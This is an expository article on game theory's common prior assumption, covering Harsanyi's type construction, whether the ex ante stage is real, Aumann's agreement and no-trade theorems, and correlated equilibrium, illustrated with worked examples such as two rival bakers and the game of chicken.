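# The common prior assumption and whether the ex ante stage of a game is real

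## Priors, types and the three stages of a game

The common prior assumption is standard in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. It applies when people have private information. For example, a bidder at an auction knows what a painting is worth to her but not what it is worth to the other bidders. Economists usually model such people as if they had all begun with the same probability distribution, called the prior, and then learned different things. A person's posterior is what she believes after taking her private information into account. The assumption is also called the Harsanyi doctrine, after the economist John Harsanyi, who gave the theory of games with private information its present form in 1967–68.

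In some games the ex ante stage is a real time, before the players receive any private information, when they share the same beliefs. Poker players, for example, all know the same things about the deck before the dealer deals. In many other games, such as those between two shopkeepers on the same street or two governments entering a negotiation, the players arrive with their opinions of each other already formed, and nobody can name a time when those opinions agreed. The model still includes an ex ante stage in these cases, and theorists disagree about what it represents when nothing in the players' history corresponds to it.

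### Two bakers

Suppose Ann and Bob run rival bakeries in one town. Each has either low or high costs and knows only their own. Bob will undercut Ann's prices if his costs are low, because doing so is then more profitable whatever she does, but he never will if his costs are high. Ann has to decide whether to open a second shop. The shop earns her 6 thousand a month if Bob doesn't undercut her and loses her 6 thousand if he does. For simplicity, assume her own costs do not change these figures.

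A state of the world is a full description of everything the players may be uncertain about. The bakers' costs settle everything else here, so there are four states. Suppose the prior gives them these probabilities:

| | Bob's costs low | Bob's costs high |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's costs low | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ann's costs high | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two bakers' costs tend to be high or low together, as they might if both buy from the same flour merchants. Each player's information partition divides the states into cells, and she cannot tell apart the states within a cell. Ann knows her row and Bob knows his column. A player's type is her private information, which here is her cost level. Morris (2018), in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, compares a type to a poker hand.

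A player conditions on her type by removing the states it rules out and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If Ann's costs are low, the remaining probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, so she gives probability 2/3 to Bob's costs also being low. If her costs are high, the remaining probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, so she gives probability 1/4 to Bob's costs being low. Bob does the same with his column, giving probability 4/5 to Ann's costs being low if his own are low and 2/5 if his own are high.

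At the interim stage, each player knows her own type but not the others'. High-cost Ann expects 6 × 3/4 − 6 × 1/4 = 3 from the second shop, so she opens it. Low-cost Ann would expect −2, so she does not. At the ex ante stage, before learning her costs, Ann would compare policies, which are rules that fix an action for each type she might turn out to be. "Open only if my costs are high" is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, while always opening and never opening are each worth 0. At the ex post stage, everyone knows the state, and Ann may find that she opened the second shop against a low-cost Bob and lost 6.

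Ann's best choice is the same whether she calculates it ex ante or at the interim stage. Harsanyi (1967) pointed out in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* that any player who maximises her expected payoff before learning her type also maximises it for each type she may have, except perhaps types of probability zero. The choice of stage matters, however, when one judges arrangements for a whole group. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which people's welfare is evaluated and in whether they account for people's incentives to misreport what they know. They gave an example of a rule that is efficient given those incentives but that everyone involved might still vote to reject.

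An event is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing it. Suppose both bakers have low costs, and consider the event that at least one of them does. Each baker knows this from their own books. But for all Ann can tell, Bob's costs are high, and a high-cost Bob would think it possible that hers were high too. So Ann does not know that Bob knows. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, set out a test due to Robert Aumann. An event is self-evident if every player knows it whenever it occurs, and an event is common knowledge at a state if it contains a self-evident event that includes that state. In the bakers' table the only self-evident event is the whole table, so the bakers have no common knowledge about costs beyond the table itself.

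### Harsanyi's problem

The founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, wrote in 1944 that they could not avoid assuming that players are completely informed about the physical characteristics of their situation. Morris quotes this remark as the pessimistic assessment that Harsanyi overturned. The assumption still allows for games like poker, where a player does not see the other hands but knows the rules, the deck and the stakes, as does everyone else at the table. Such a player is said to have complete but imperfect information. Players have incomplete information when they are unsure of the game itself: what the others want, what they can do, or how much they know. Harsanyi thought it a serious defect that the theory had almost nothing to offer such players, since many real economic, political and military situations involve incomplete information.

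He traced the lack of progress to an infinite regress. If two players do not know each other's payoffs, what player 1 should do depends on what she expects player 2's payoffs to be (her first-order expectation). It also depends on what she thinks player 2 expects her payoffs to be, since that will shape his behaviour, on what she thinks he thinks she expects his payoffs to be, and so on. Written as probabilities, the second level is a distribution over distributions, and the third is a distribution over those. With n players, each has n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones. The bakers avoid the regress only because Bob's decision to undercut depends solely on his own costs. If it also depended on whether he expected a second shop, Ann would have to ask what he believed about her costs, and the regress would begin.

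Aumann had already shown that one can define such towers of distributions rigorously. Harsanyi complained that they were hopelessly cumbersome for analysing games.

### Nature draws the types

He dealt with this problem by replacing the game with a different one that has the same strategic content. The first step is to combine everything private about a player into a single object, the player's type. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs and finances or how much the other has found out about it. A firm's type therefore includes its information and beliefs about its rival as well as its own costs and resources.

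Next, a chance move, which later writers attribute to a player called Nature, draws a type for every player from a joint probability distribution that all the players know. Each player learns only her own type and then chooses an action. Everyone now knows the rules, and the uncertainty is about the outcome of a draw, as in poker, so the new game is one of complete but imperfect information and the ordinary tools apply to it. A strategy is a function from types to actions, like Ann's rule of opening only if her costs are high. In the second part of the paper, Harsanyi showed that each Nash equilibrium of the new game (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing her own strategy alone) yields what he called a Bayesian equilibrium of the original.

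The distribution still contains the regress of beliefs about beliefs. Low-cost Ann assigns probability 2/3 to facing a Bob who gives 4/5 to her costs being low, and 1/3 to facing a Bob who gives it 2/5. The four numbers in the table also determine her beliefs about his beliefs about hers, and so on at every higher level. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* states more generally that a set of types with a prior generates an infinite hierarchy of beliefs for every type, and that each such hierarchy is consistent by construction.

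Low-cost Ann must think about what high-cost Ann would do, even though she knows her own cost is low. Aumann (1987) explains in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that the other players do not know which signal she received, so their actions depend on what they think she would have done after each one. She must therefore first survey the whole situation as an outside observer would, including the signals she knows she did not get.

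The probabilities in the original game are personal opinions, while those in the new game are the odds of a lottery. Harsanyi postulated that a player who follows Bayesian principles uses her own probabilities exactly as she would use known objective ones of the same size, so if the numbers match she should play both games alike. He claimed this only from the standpoint of one player at a time. If Bob describes the situation with different functions, his equivalent lottery may differ from Ann's, or he may have none.

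Harsanyi also offered three interpretations of the draw. In the first, the players exist at the start and chance then determines their attributes. He called this assumption "unrealistic" because it seems to imply that a player exists for a while without knowing her own type. He thought it did little harm so long as one analysed the game type by type, but that it caused problems when one treated players as choosing whole policies before they knew their types.

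In the second picture, a lottery selects the players themselves from populations of possible players. Ann always had her cost level, but the lottery could have put somebody else in her bakery. Harsanyi thought that this picture best represented the real social process behind a game. It shows that process as it would look to an outsider who had all the information the players share but none of their private information. It doesn't meet the formal definition of a game, though, because a game's players must be fixed before its first move.

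Reinhard Selten suggested the third picture to Harsanyi. In it, low-cost Ann and high-cost Ann are separate players, and so are the two Bobs. All four choose an action, and a lottery then picks one Ann and one Bob whose choices will count. Each player knows their own type from the beginning. The drawback is that two of the four players are fictitious.

### Consistency and the common prior

A single lottery can play this role only if the players' beliefs fit it. Harsanyi's consistency condition requires a joint distribution over types such that what each type of each player believes about the others equals that distribution conditioned on that type. The bakers' beliefs satisfy this condition, and the distribution can be recovered from them. Let LH be the state in which Ann's costs are low and Bob's are high, with the other states labeled in the same order. Low-cost Ann's belief of 2/3 implies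 that LL is twice as likely as LH. High-cost Bob's 2/5 implies that LH is two thirds as likely as HH, and high-cost Ann's 1/4 implies that HH is three times as likely as HL. Only the table's probabilities satisfy all three ratios, and they also yield low-cost Bob's belief of 4/5.

If only high-cost Bob's belief changes, so that he gives 4/5 instead of 2/5 to Ann having low costs, then LH must be four times as likely as HH. Multiplying along the chain now makes LL twenty-four times as likely as HL, but low-cost Bob's belief still requires LL to be four times as likely as HL. No single prior could therefore have produced all of these beliefs, even though each is sensible on its own and neither baker has made a mistake in probability.

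Harsanyi did not rule such cases out. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, he separated consistent from inconsistent games, showed that the underlying distribution is essentially unique when it exists, and recommended consistent models unless there were special reasons not to use them. His theory also covers inconsistent games, for which Selten's picture is the more useful one. It treats each type as a separate player with her own beliefs, so no single lottery has to generate all the types' beliefs.

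The common prior assumption (CPA) states the condition for a general set of states. Let Ω be a finite set of states, and let Pᵢ(ω) be the cell of player i's partition that contains the state ω, which is to say everything she considers possible there. The CPA holds if there is one probability distribution p on Ω such that, for every player i, every state ω and every event E,

i's probability for E at ω = p(E | Pᵢ(ω)) = p(E ∩ Pᵢ(ω)) / p(Pᵢ(ω)),

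wherever the cell has positive probability. Aumann reaches the same place by giving each player a prior of her own and assuming that all of these priors are equal.

He adds that the assumption does not imply that players have the same posteriors. If both bakers have low costs, Ann assigns probability 2/3 to both having low costs and Bob assigns 4/5, although they share a prior. The CPA excludes differences in belief that no difference in information could explain. It does not require the shared prior to be accurate, so two people can start from the same bad distribution.

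### Where the earlier stage comes from

The formal model is the same whether or not the draw took place. Dekel and Gul give an example in which, for practical purposes, it did. Two firms are interested in a tract of land that may hold oil, and each can take one soil sample. Published experiments have established how likely oil is on such land and how soil samples vary with the amount of oil beneath. Before either firm digs, both have the same information and understand the same physical procedure. Afterwards, each has a sample the other has not seen. The asymmetric information therefore follows a real ex ante stage, and the prior in the model is something both firms could have looked up.

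The case also settles a difficulty about common knowledge. Saying that Ann knows that Bob knows something assumes that Ann knows which states Bob's information lets him tell apart, and that Bob knows she knows this. The players must therefore have, in some informal sense, common knowledge of the model itself, and it is easy to see how they could when the procedure is public.

Dekel and Gul contrast this with players who already have perceptions of the world that no commonly known physical environment produced. Following Harsanyi, they reserve the term "incomplete information" for this second case. Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook, as quoted in *Bayesian Games* (2010), also defines the term by timing. Information is incomplete if some players already hold private information at the first moment when they can begin to plan, so the players could not have planned together before then.

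The word "type" has two meanings. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, distinguish types that represent hard information, such as the result of a study of an object up for auction, from types that represent only a player's beliefs about the facts and other people's beliefs. A type of the second kind is a modelling device, and they insist that it is not an object in the world.

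The bakers could belong to either case. Suppose the town's flour merchant awarded cheap contracts by a draw last spring, and both bakers read a notice giving the odds in the table. Before the draw, they could have met and agreed on what each would do in every outcome. Now suppose instead that there was no draw. Ann inherited her bakery, Bob moved in from elsewhere, and the views they formed of each other happen to fit the same table. Under Harsanyi's equivalence, the bakers should play the same way in both towns. But in the second town, nobody has ever assigned the table's probability of 0.6 to Ann having low costs. Ann has always known her costs, and Bob's probability is either 4/5 or 2/5. Dekel and Gul conclude that where no real ex ante stage existed, neither ex ante efficiency nor the common prior assumption makes sense. Harsanyi's outside observer could hold the 0.6, but he is not one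 of the players, so it is unclear whose probability it is and why Ann and Bob's present beliefs should have to fit it.

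## The case for a common prior

If no draw produced Ann and Bob's beliefs, a defender of the CPA needs another reason why those beliefs should fit a single table. They are unlikely to fit one by chance. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman 2007) showed that in two-player models of most shapes, including the bakers', arbitrarily small changes in the players' beliefs can eliminate a common prior.

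Economists nevertheless make the assumption almost everywhere. Aumann observed in 1987 that an author who writes "let p be the probability" gives every player the same p, and that nearly all work on auctions, insurance and bargaining under private information does this. He found it odd, because economists took their theory of decision from the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage showed in 1954 that a person whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. He derived both the utilities and the probabilities separately for each person. Economists let utilities vary between people but in practice gave everybody the same probabilities. Aumann defended this difference in treatment with three arguments, which concern rationality, expert advice and method.

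### Same information, same probabilities

Aumann argued that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. If he is right, a rational Ann and Bob would hold the same distribution if they had learned nothing separately. Each one's present beliefs are then that distribution conditioned on what he or she knows, which is what the CPA requires.

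But no two people have always received the same information. Hellman mentions the objection that everyone takes in different sensory data from birth and interprets it through their own picture of the world. The two oil firms come close to having the same information about one tract of land, since both have read the same experiments. For the bakers, the argument depends on what they would believe in a condition neither has ever been in. Aumann also had a version of the argument about "empty shells", which he left out of the published paper. Gilboa (1992) documents his reasons in *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired*.

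The premise about rationality also goes beyond Savage's theory, whose axioms require each person's preferences to be consistent but do not compare one person with another. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, took up Aumann's question of why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities, and argued that their usual idea of rationality does not entail a common prior. Aumann accepted that the CPA was the one part of his model that did not follow from the Bayesian approach. He thought Savage might still have welcomed it, since Savage tried to rid probabilities of personal elements and invited further criteria of reasonable judgment. Aumann suggested that the CPA could be added to Savage's system with an axiom that risk-averse people who have the same information, and whose rationality is common knowledge, never bet against each other. But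 someone who doubts the CPA will doubt that axiom for the same reason. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, objects similarly to Aumann's whole defence, arguing that the claim that only information can explain differences in probability already assumes a common prior.

Philosophers have the same dispute about evidence in general. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude to any proposition. Permissivists deny this. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* states a Bayesian form of uniqueness, on which there is one prior such that a person is fully rational only if her confidence in every proposition equals that prior conditioned on her evidence. This view implies that fully rational people share a prior, as Aumann assumes.

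Defenders of uniqueness usually argue that without it, a person's beliefs would be arbitrary. If the same evidence allowed both 0.5 and 0.7, a person who settled on 0.7 would have to admit that nothing she knew favoured it over 0.5. Permissivists answer that people can differ without error in, for example, how much they value simplicity or how fast they generalise from a few cases. Suppose two people watch a coin land heads three times in four tosses. The first began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, and now gives probability 2/3 to heads on the next toss. The second began fairly confident that the coin was fair, as confident as the first would have been after seeing nine heads and nine tails, and now gives 13/24. Both have conditioned correctly on the same tosses, so a defender of uniqueness has to show that at least one of them started with the wrong prior.

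Harsanyi thought that one could settle such cases, and Hédoin reports that he proposed criteria such as simplicity and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to think any of them more likely than another. But the principle gives different answers depending on how one describes the situation. The probability that both bakers have low costs is 1/4 if one applies the principle to their four states, but 1/3 if one applies it to the number of low-cost bakers, which may be zero, one or two.

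Hédoin also has an objection specific to games. Ann is unsure about Bob's decisions, among other things, and his decisions depend on his own prior. A set of criteria will lead her to the right probabilities only if Bob uses the same criteria, and she must also judge whether he does. A rule for choosing priors may work well among people who already expect each other to follow it, but it cannot create that expectation.

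According to Lederman, many subjective Bayesians hold a more moderate position. They allow that rational people's priors sometimes differ, but think that particular groups share a prior on particular subjects, as scientists might after similar training. This would justify the CPA in some models but not others. The assumption would also become a claim about the history of the people in the model, which a modeller would have to defend case by case.

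### Tastes and expert advice

Aumann's second argument starts from how people talk about probabilities. They ask experts for probabilities and criticise one another for wishful thinking, but it would be silly to call someone's tastes unbiased or to ask an expert what one's own tastes should be. He had made a related point in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) about the Delphi technique, a practical method for reconciling a group's probability estimates. He wrote that reconciling them makes sense if people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately.

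These practices are good evidence that some probability estimates are better than others, but the CPA requires more, because it allows only one prior. A ban on wishful thinking would stop Ann from letting her desire for a second shop convince her that Bob's costs are high. It would not affect the two people watching the coin, who have no stake in how it lands. A patient can also learn from his doctor without sharing her prior. Her estimate reflects thousands of cases he has not seen, so he can use it even if he would have weighed those cases somewhat differently. When two doctors have seen the same cases and still disagree, the habit of consulting experts does not help him choose between them.

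### Isolating the effects of information

The third argument is about method. If the players in a model share a prior, an economist can attribute any effect of their differing beliefs to differences in information. Critics of allowing different priors worry that a modeller who can choose each player's prior freely can explain any behaviour. Aumann illustrated the danger with a game in which one player wins whatever the other loses. The numbers below are the row player's winnings.

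| | Safe | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| B | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee herself at least 1 by playing Safe, and the column player can limit his loss to 1 by doing the same. Standard theory predicts that both will play Safe. Now suppose that both play only A or B, and that their priors differ. Whichever of the two she plays, the row player thinks the column player has made the same choice with probability 2/3. He puts the probability of a match at only 1/3. She expects to win 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, and so does he, even though their winnings must add up to zero. Safe would bring either of them only 2, so both are maximising their expected payoffs. Aumann complained that results like this hide the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to analyse.

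The example shows that rationality alone restricts behaviour very little when players can have any priors. Hédoin reports Morris's reply that the same is true of preferences. An economist who can pick any utility function for each player also has great freedom, yet nobody concludes that all players must have the same tastes. Allowing different probabilities is no more ad hoc than allowing different preferences. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but economists must still find evidence about people's priors, as they already do for tastes. Some prefer to avoid that work by treating differences in priors as errors in processing information, which keeps the common prior and moves the disagreement to another part of the model.

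Morris also disputed the claim that anything can happen once priors differ. How far two people can openly disagree depends on how far apart their priors are, and one can work out the limit from the proof of Aumann's agreement theorem.

### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann proved the agreement theorem in 1976. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if their information is quite different. He published the theorem "with some diffidence" because he considered the mathematics trivial.

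To prove it, let A be the event and let P be the smallest self-evident event that contains the true state. Anything that is common knowledge at the true state holds throughout P. P is a union of cells of player 1's partition. If it is common knowledge that her posterior for A is q₁, then it is q₁ in each of these cells, so p(A ∩ C) = q₁ p(C) for each cell C. Summing over the cells gives p(A ∩ P) = q₁ p(P), so q₁ = p(A | P). P is also a union of player 2's cells, so the same steps give q₂ = p(A | P), and the two posteriors are equal.

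Players with a common prior can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally likely states. Player 1 can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and player 2 only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. The event is {1, 4} and the true state is 1. Player 1's posterior is 1/2 in every state, so player 2 knows it. Player 2's posterior is 1/3 in both of the states player 1 considers possible, so she knows it. But player 2 does not know that she knows it, because he thinks the state might be 3. In state 3, player 1 would think the state might be 4, where player 2's posterior would be 1.

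Player 2 now announces that his posterior is 1/3, so everyone can rule out state 4. This does not change player 1's posterior, since she had already ruled out state 4. But if the state had been 3, she would now know it, and her posterior would have fallen to 0. When she announces that her posterior is still 1/2, player 2 can therefore rule out state 3 as well. That leaves him with {1, 2} and a posterior of 1/2, the same as hers.

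Real exchanges may take longer. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with the same uniform prior over a coin's bias, and each privately sees four tosses. One sees three heads and reports a posterior of 2/3, while the other sees one head and reports 1/3. A single toss could have produced either report, so neither person can tell how much evidence the other has, and they may have to revise and report again. Aumann concluded that the exchange continues until the posteriors are equal. Lederman cites a 2005 paper in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found that the complexity of the process is not a major barrier to agreement.

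If the players have different priors p₁ and p₂, the same proof gives q₁ = p₁(A | P) and q₂ = p₂(A | P). Their remaining disagreement is the difference between their priors, conditioned on what is common knowledge. Hellman generalized this into a limit on disagreement. From the posteriors in any two-player model, he calculates a particular pair of priors, one for each player. For any quantity, such as the value of a share, ε is the difference between its expected values under these two priors. If the players' expectations of that quantity are common knowledge, they differ by exactly ε. If it is common knowledge only that player 1's expectation is at least as high as player 2's, it cannot also be common knowledge that the two expectations differ by more than ε. Aumann's theorem is the case in which ε is zero.

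Many people have taken the agreement theorem as an argument against common priors. Morris called this perhaps the most compelling argument of all: people with a common prior could not publicly disagree about anything, yet apparently rational people seem to do so often. Lederman's examples are scientists who have debated for decades and jurors who have deliberated through a long trial. Kurz (2006) calls diversity of belief an empirical fact and describes a school of economists who think different probability models are inevitable in a complex world.

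Aumann acknowledged the objection in his original paper but did not think it conclusive. He answered that people who respect each other's judgment may still suspect each other of ignoring unpleasant information or of making systematic errors, such as the biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. This answer keeps the common prior but gives up another assumption of most common-prior models, that it is common knowledge that everyone conditions correctly. If Ann suspects Bob of bias, the two of them lack that common knowledge.

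### Trade and speculation

Economists have tested the theorem's premises against financial markets, where people bet money on their disagreements. Suppose Bob offers Ann a bet that pays her t, which may be negative, and costs him the same amount. Both care only about expected money, and it is common knowledge that each expects to gain. Then Ann's expectation of t is positive in each of her cells within P, so the average of t over P is positive. Bob's expectation of −t is positive in each of his cells, so the average of t over P is also negative. This is impossible with a common prior, because the two averages are then the same number. Informally, Bob's eagerness to bet is evidence about what he knows, and Ann should take it into account before accepting.

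Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this reasoning to trade in general in 1982. *Trade and Information* (Morris 2009) sets out the conditions of their no-trade theorem. The theorem assumes that no trader is risk-seeking and that, before private signals arrive, no mutually beneficial trades remain in contracts that depend only on facts that affect the traders' payoffs. It also assumes that the traders agree on how likely each signal is given those facts. If it is then common knowledge that everyone finds a proposed trade in such contracts at least as good as not trading, everyone is indifferent between trading and not trading. If the traders are also all strictly risk-averse, the trade is zero.

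The condition that traders interpret signals in the same way is weaker than the CPA. It allows two investors to begin with different opinions about whether a company will succeed, since they can trade on that difference before the news comes. Morris (1994) extended the no-trade theorems to differing priors in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* and showed that only some differences produce trade. Later theorems do the reverse, inferring a common prior from the absence of agreeable bets.

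In one of Morris's examples, a disagreement about the accuracy of a signal does produce trade. Alice and Bob agree that two states are equally likely, but only Alice receives a signal about which one is true. She thinks the signal is right with probability 3/4, while Bob thinks it is right with probability 2/3. Alice will predict the state, and Bob will pay her $24 if she is right and collect $60 from her if she is wrong. She expects to gain 24 × 3/4 − 60 × 1/4 = $3, and he expects to gain 60 × 1/3 − 24 × 2/3 = $4. The bet favours Alice if the signal is right with probability above 5/7 and Bob if the probability is below 5/7, so both accept only because their estimates lie on either side of that number.

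Under a common prior, people need a reason to trade other than their beliefs. A pension fund may need cash, for instance, or a farmer may want insurance against a fall in prices. Morris judges that there is too much trade in financial markets for such motives to explain, and concludes that models of these markets should relax the CPA. Hellman lists other possible explanations, including attitudes to risk, limits on people's reasoning, a lack of common knowledge, and the costs and errors of passing on information. A lack of common knowledge explains less than one might expect. Morris notes that the no-trade result still holds approximately if near-certainty replaces certainty at every level, so that everyone is nearly sure of the relevant facts, nearly sure that everyone else is nearly sure, and so on.

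The volume of trade is therefore strong evidence that at least one of the theorem's conditions fails, but weaker evidence about which one. Alice's 3/4 could come from a difference in priors or from a mistake about how good her signal is, and she would accept the bet either way.

### Sharing a prior without knowing it

Lederman defends common priors against the argument from disagreement by finding an unstated premise in it. In Aumann's models, the players have the same prior, and it is common knowledge which prior they have. The claim that rational people with the same evidence hold the same beliefs does not support the assumption of common knowledge.

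His simplest example has six states and two players, called Evens and Odds. Evens learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the state, and Odds learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. Evens has a uniform prior in every state. Odds also has a uniform prior when the state is one of the first three, but when it is one of the last three, his prior gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the other five states. Evens therefore gives the event {2, 4, 6} probability 1/2 in every state, and Odds gives it 1/3. In the last three states, Odds gets 1/3 because his prior gives 2/9 to states 4 and 6 together and 6/9 to {4, 5, 6}. Each player's posterior is the same in every state, so both posteriors are common knowledge.

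Suppose the true state is 1. Evens and Odds have the same prior, both condition on it correctly, and they agree to disagree. Aumann's proof fails when it sums over a player's cells, because Odds does not use the same prior p in both of his. The players share a prior, but it is not common knowledge that they do. Odds thinks the state may be 3. In state 3, Evens would think it may be 4, and in state 4, Odds would have a different prior. In a second example, Lederman makes it common knowledge that the players share a prior but not which prior it is, and they still disagree, with posteriors of 2/3 and 1/2. He also gives examples where the players disagree when their prior is common knowledge but it is not common knowledge that both condition on it correctly.

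Lederman suggests that rational people could be unsure which prior is the rational one, because the answer might depend on physical facts they have not discovered, or might be as hard to work out as an unsolved problem in mathematics. He is unsure whether the rational prior assigns a probability below 0.5 to spacetime being supersymmetric, and he thinks certainty either way would be overconfident.

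Aumann argued in 1987 that players cannot be uncertain about each other's priors. A state is supposed to describe everything, so if Ann is unsure of Bob's prior, the modeller should split the state into several, one for each prior he might have. Lederman's states are already split this way, and the description of state 4 includes Odds's different prior. A follower of Aumann could answer that a distribution which changes with the state already reflects some information. On this view, the real prior is an earlier one that covers the different distributions Odds might have had. But the players would then have to agree on that earlier prior, and one can ask again why they should.

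Hanson (2006) offers a reason for agreement at that earlier level. He proved that Bayesians who have beliefs about where priors come from, and who agree enough about the origins of their own, must have the same priors. Suppose Ann is hopeful by temperament and Bob is gloomy, and both accept that they inherited these temperaments through a process unrelated to anyone's baking costs. Ann then has no reason to trust her starting point over Bob's. If she keeps to it anyway, she has to believe that whatever shaped her outlook was better connected to the facts than whatever shaped his, and Bob has to believe the reverse if he keeps to his.

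## Correlated equilibrium and what the common prior adds to rationality

Aumann defended the CPA in 1987 because he used it to prove a theorem about how rational players act. Game theorists usually predict a Nash equilibrium, but he found it hard to say why players would play one. Each player has a reason to play their part only if they expect the others to play theirs, and many games have several Nash equilibria. The Bayesian view starts from the individual player, who is unsure what the others will do. She should assign probabilities to their actions, as she should for anything else she is unsure about, and choose what is best given those probabilities. Aumann showed that this view, which critics had thought inconsistent with equilibrium, leads to an equilibrium if the players share a prior, although to a more general kind than Nash's.

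### Private recommendations

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff.

| | Swerve | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Drive on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and gets 2 while the other drives on and gets 7. In the third, each driver independently swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4⅔.

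Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only her own part. A driver who hears "swerve" knows the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction. She expects 6 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2 = 4 if she obeys and 7 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 3.5 if she drives on. A driver who hears "drive on" knows the other will swerve, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. Both therefore obey, and before the draw each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. No lottery over the Nash equilibria gives both drivers 5, since their payoffs in any Nash equilibrium total at most 9⅓.

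The mediator's distribution is a correlated equilibrium: no player gains by departing from the action drawn for her. Let p be a distribution over action profiles, and let a₋ᵢ stand for a list of the actions of everyone except player i. Then p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of her actions aᵢ and bᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where uᵢ is her payoff and the sum runs over all the lists a₋ᵢ. Dividing the sum by the total probability of aᵢ gives the amount she expects to gain by playing aᵢ instead of bᵢ when the mediator recommends aᵢ.

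The inequality implies that a driver who hears "swerve" will obey only if the probability that both swerve is at most twice the probability that she swerves and the other drives on. The mediator can raise the probability of both swerving to 1/2, with 1/4 on each outcome in which only one swerves, and each driver's expected payoff is then 5.25. If he raised it further, a driver who heard "swerve" would drive on. A Nash equilibrium is the special case of a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are statistically independent.

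The drivers can do without a mediator if they observe related events. Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C happens, each with probability 1/3. The row driver observes only whether A has happened, and drives on if it has and swerves otherwise. The column driver does the same with C. Together they produce the mediator's three outcomes with the same probabilities. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, trace this device to the 1974 paper in which Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium. They also review laboratory experiments with real mediators. In one, which used a version of chicken, subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium, but only 53% of those that did not.

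In all these cases, a player decides whether to obey after receiving her recommendation. Players who can commit themselves before the draw sometimes do better. Forges and Ray give a game whose only correlated equilibrium pays each player 3. A mediator offers to draw one of three outcomes, which pay the row player 3, 7 and 2, with equal probability. She expects 4 if both players commit themselves to obey, and at most 8/3 if she alone refuses. But if she learned that the draw had picked the third outcome and was still free to disobey, she would switch actions and get 4 instead of 2. This arrangement, a coarse correlated equilibrium, works only if the players can really commit themselves at the ex ante stage.

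### From rationality to equilibrium

Aumann's theorem applies to players who have no mediator and have made no agreement. He used the model of states, partitions and priors from the previous sections, but let each state ω also specify the action sᵢ(ω) of every player i. Each player knows her own action, so it is the same throughout each cell of her partition. She is rational at ω if her action there maximises her expected payoff given her information. The theorem is that if every player is rational in every state and all share the prior p, then the distribution of their actions under p is a correlated equilibrium. Assuming rationality in every state amounts to assuming common knowledge of rationality, because whatever is true in every state is common knowledge.

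To prove it, take an action a that player i chooses in some cells of her partition, and any alternative b. In each cell P where she chooses a, rationality implies that

Σ p(ω | P) × [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(ω)) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ(ω))] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states in P. Multiplying by the cell's prior probability p(P) turns p(ω | P) into p(ω). Now add up these inequalities over all the cells in which she chooses a, and group together the states in which the other players take the same actions. The result is

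Σ p(a, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

which is the inequality that defines a correlated equilibrium.

So far the proof has used only player i's own prior. If the players had different priors, each player's inequalities would hold for the distribution of actions under her own prior, but possibly not under anyone else's. The proof needs the shared prior only at the end, to ensure that a single distribution satisfies every player's inequalities. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2007), in *Proof of Proposition 3.11*, likewise use rationality to get a correlated equilibrium and the CPA to make it an objective one, meaning that all players assign the same probabilities.

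The converse also holds. Given any correlated equilibrium, let the states be its action profiles and let each player learn only her own action. Everyone is then rational in every state that has positive probability.

Each player in this model takes a definite action in each state, without randomizing, and the probabilities express the other players' uncertainty about that action. If a real draw selected the state, the distribution gives the odds of that draw. Otherwise it gives the beliefs of an outside observer who has the shared prior and no private information. Unlike this observer, a driver who has received a signal does not assign 1/3 to each of the three outcomes. A driver who swerves assigns probability 1/2 to the other swerving, and one who drives on is certain that the other will swerve. Aumann allowed "information" to include a person's upbringing and genetic makeup, which would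 place the observer's standpoint before anything that distinguishes one player from another.

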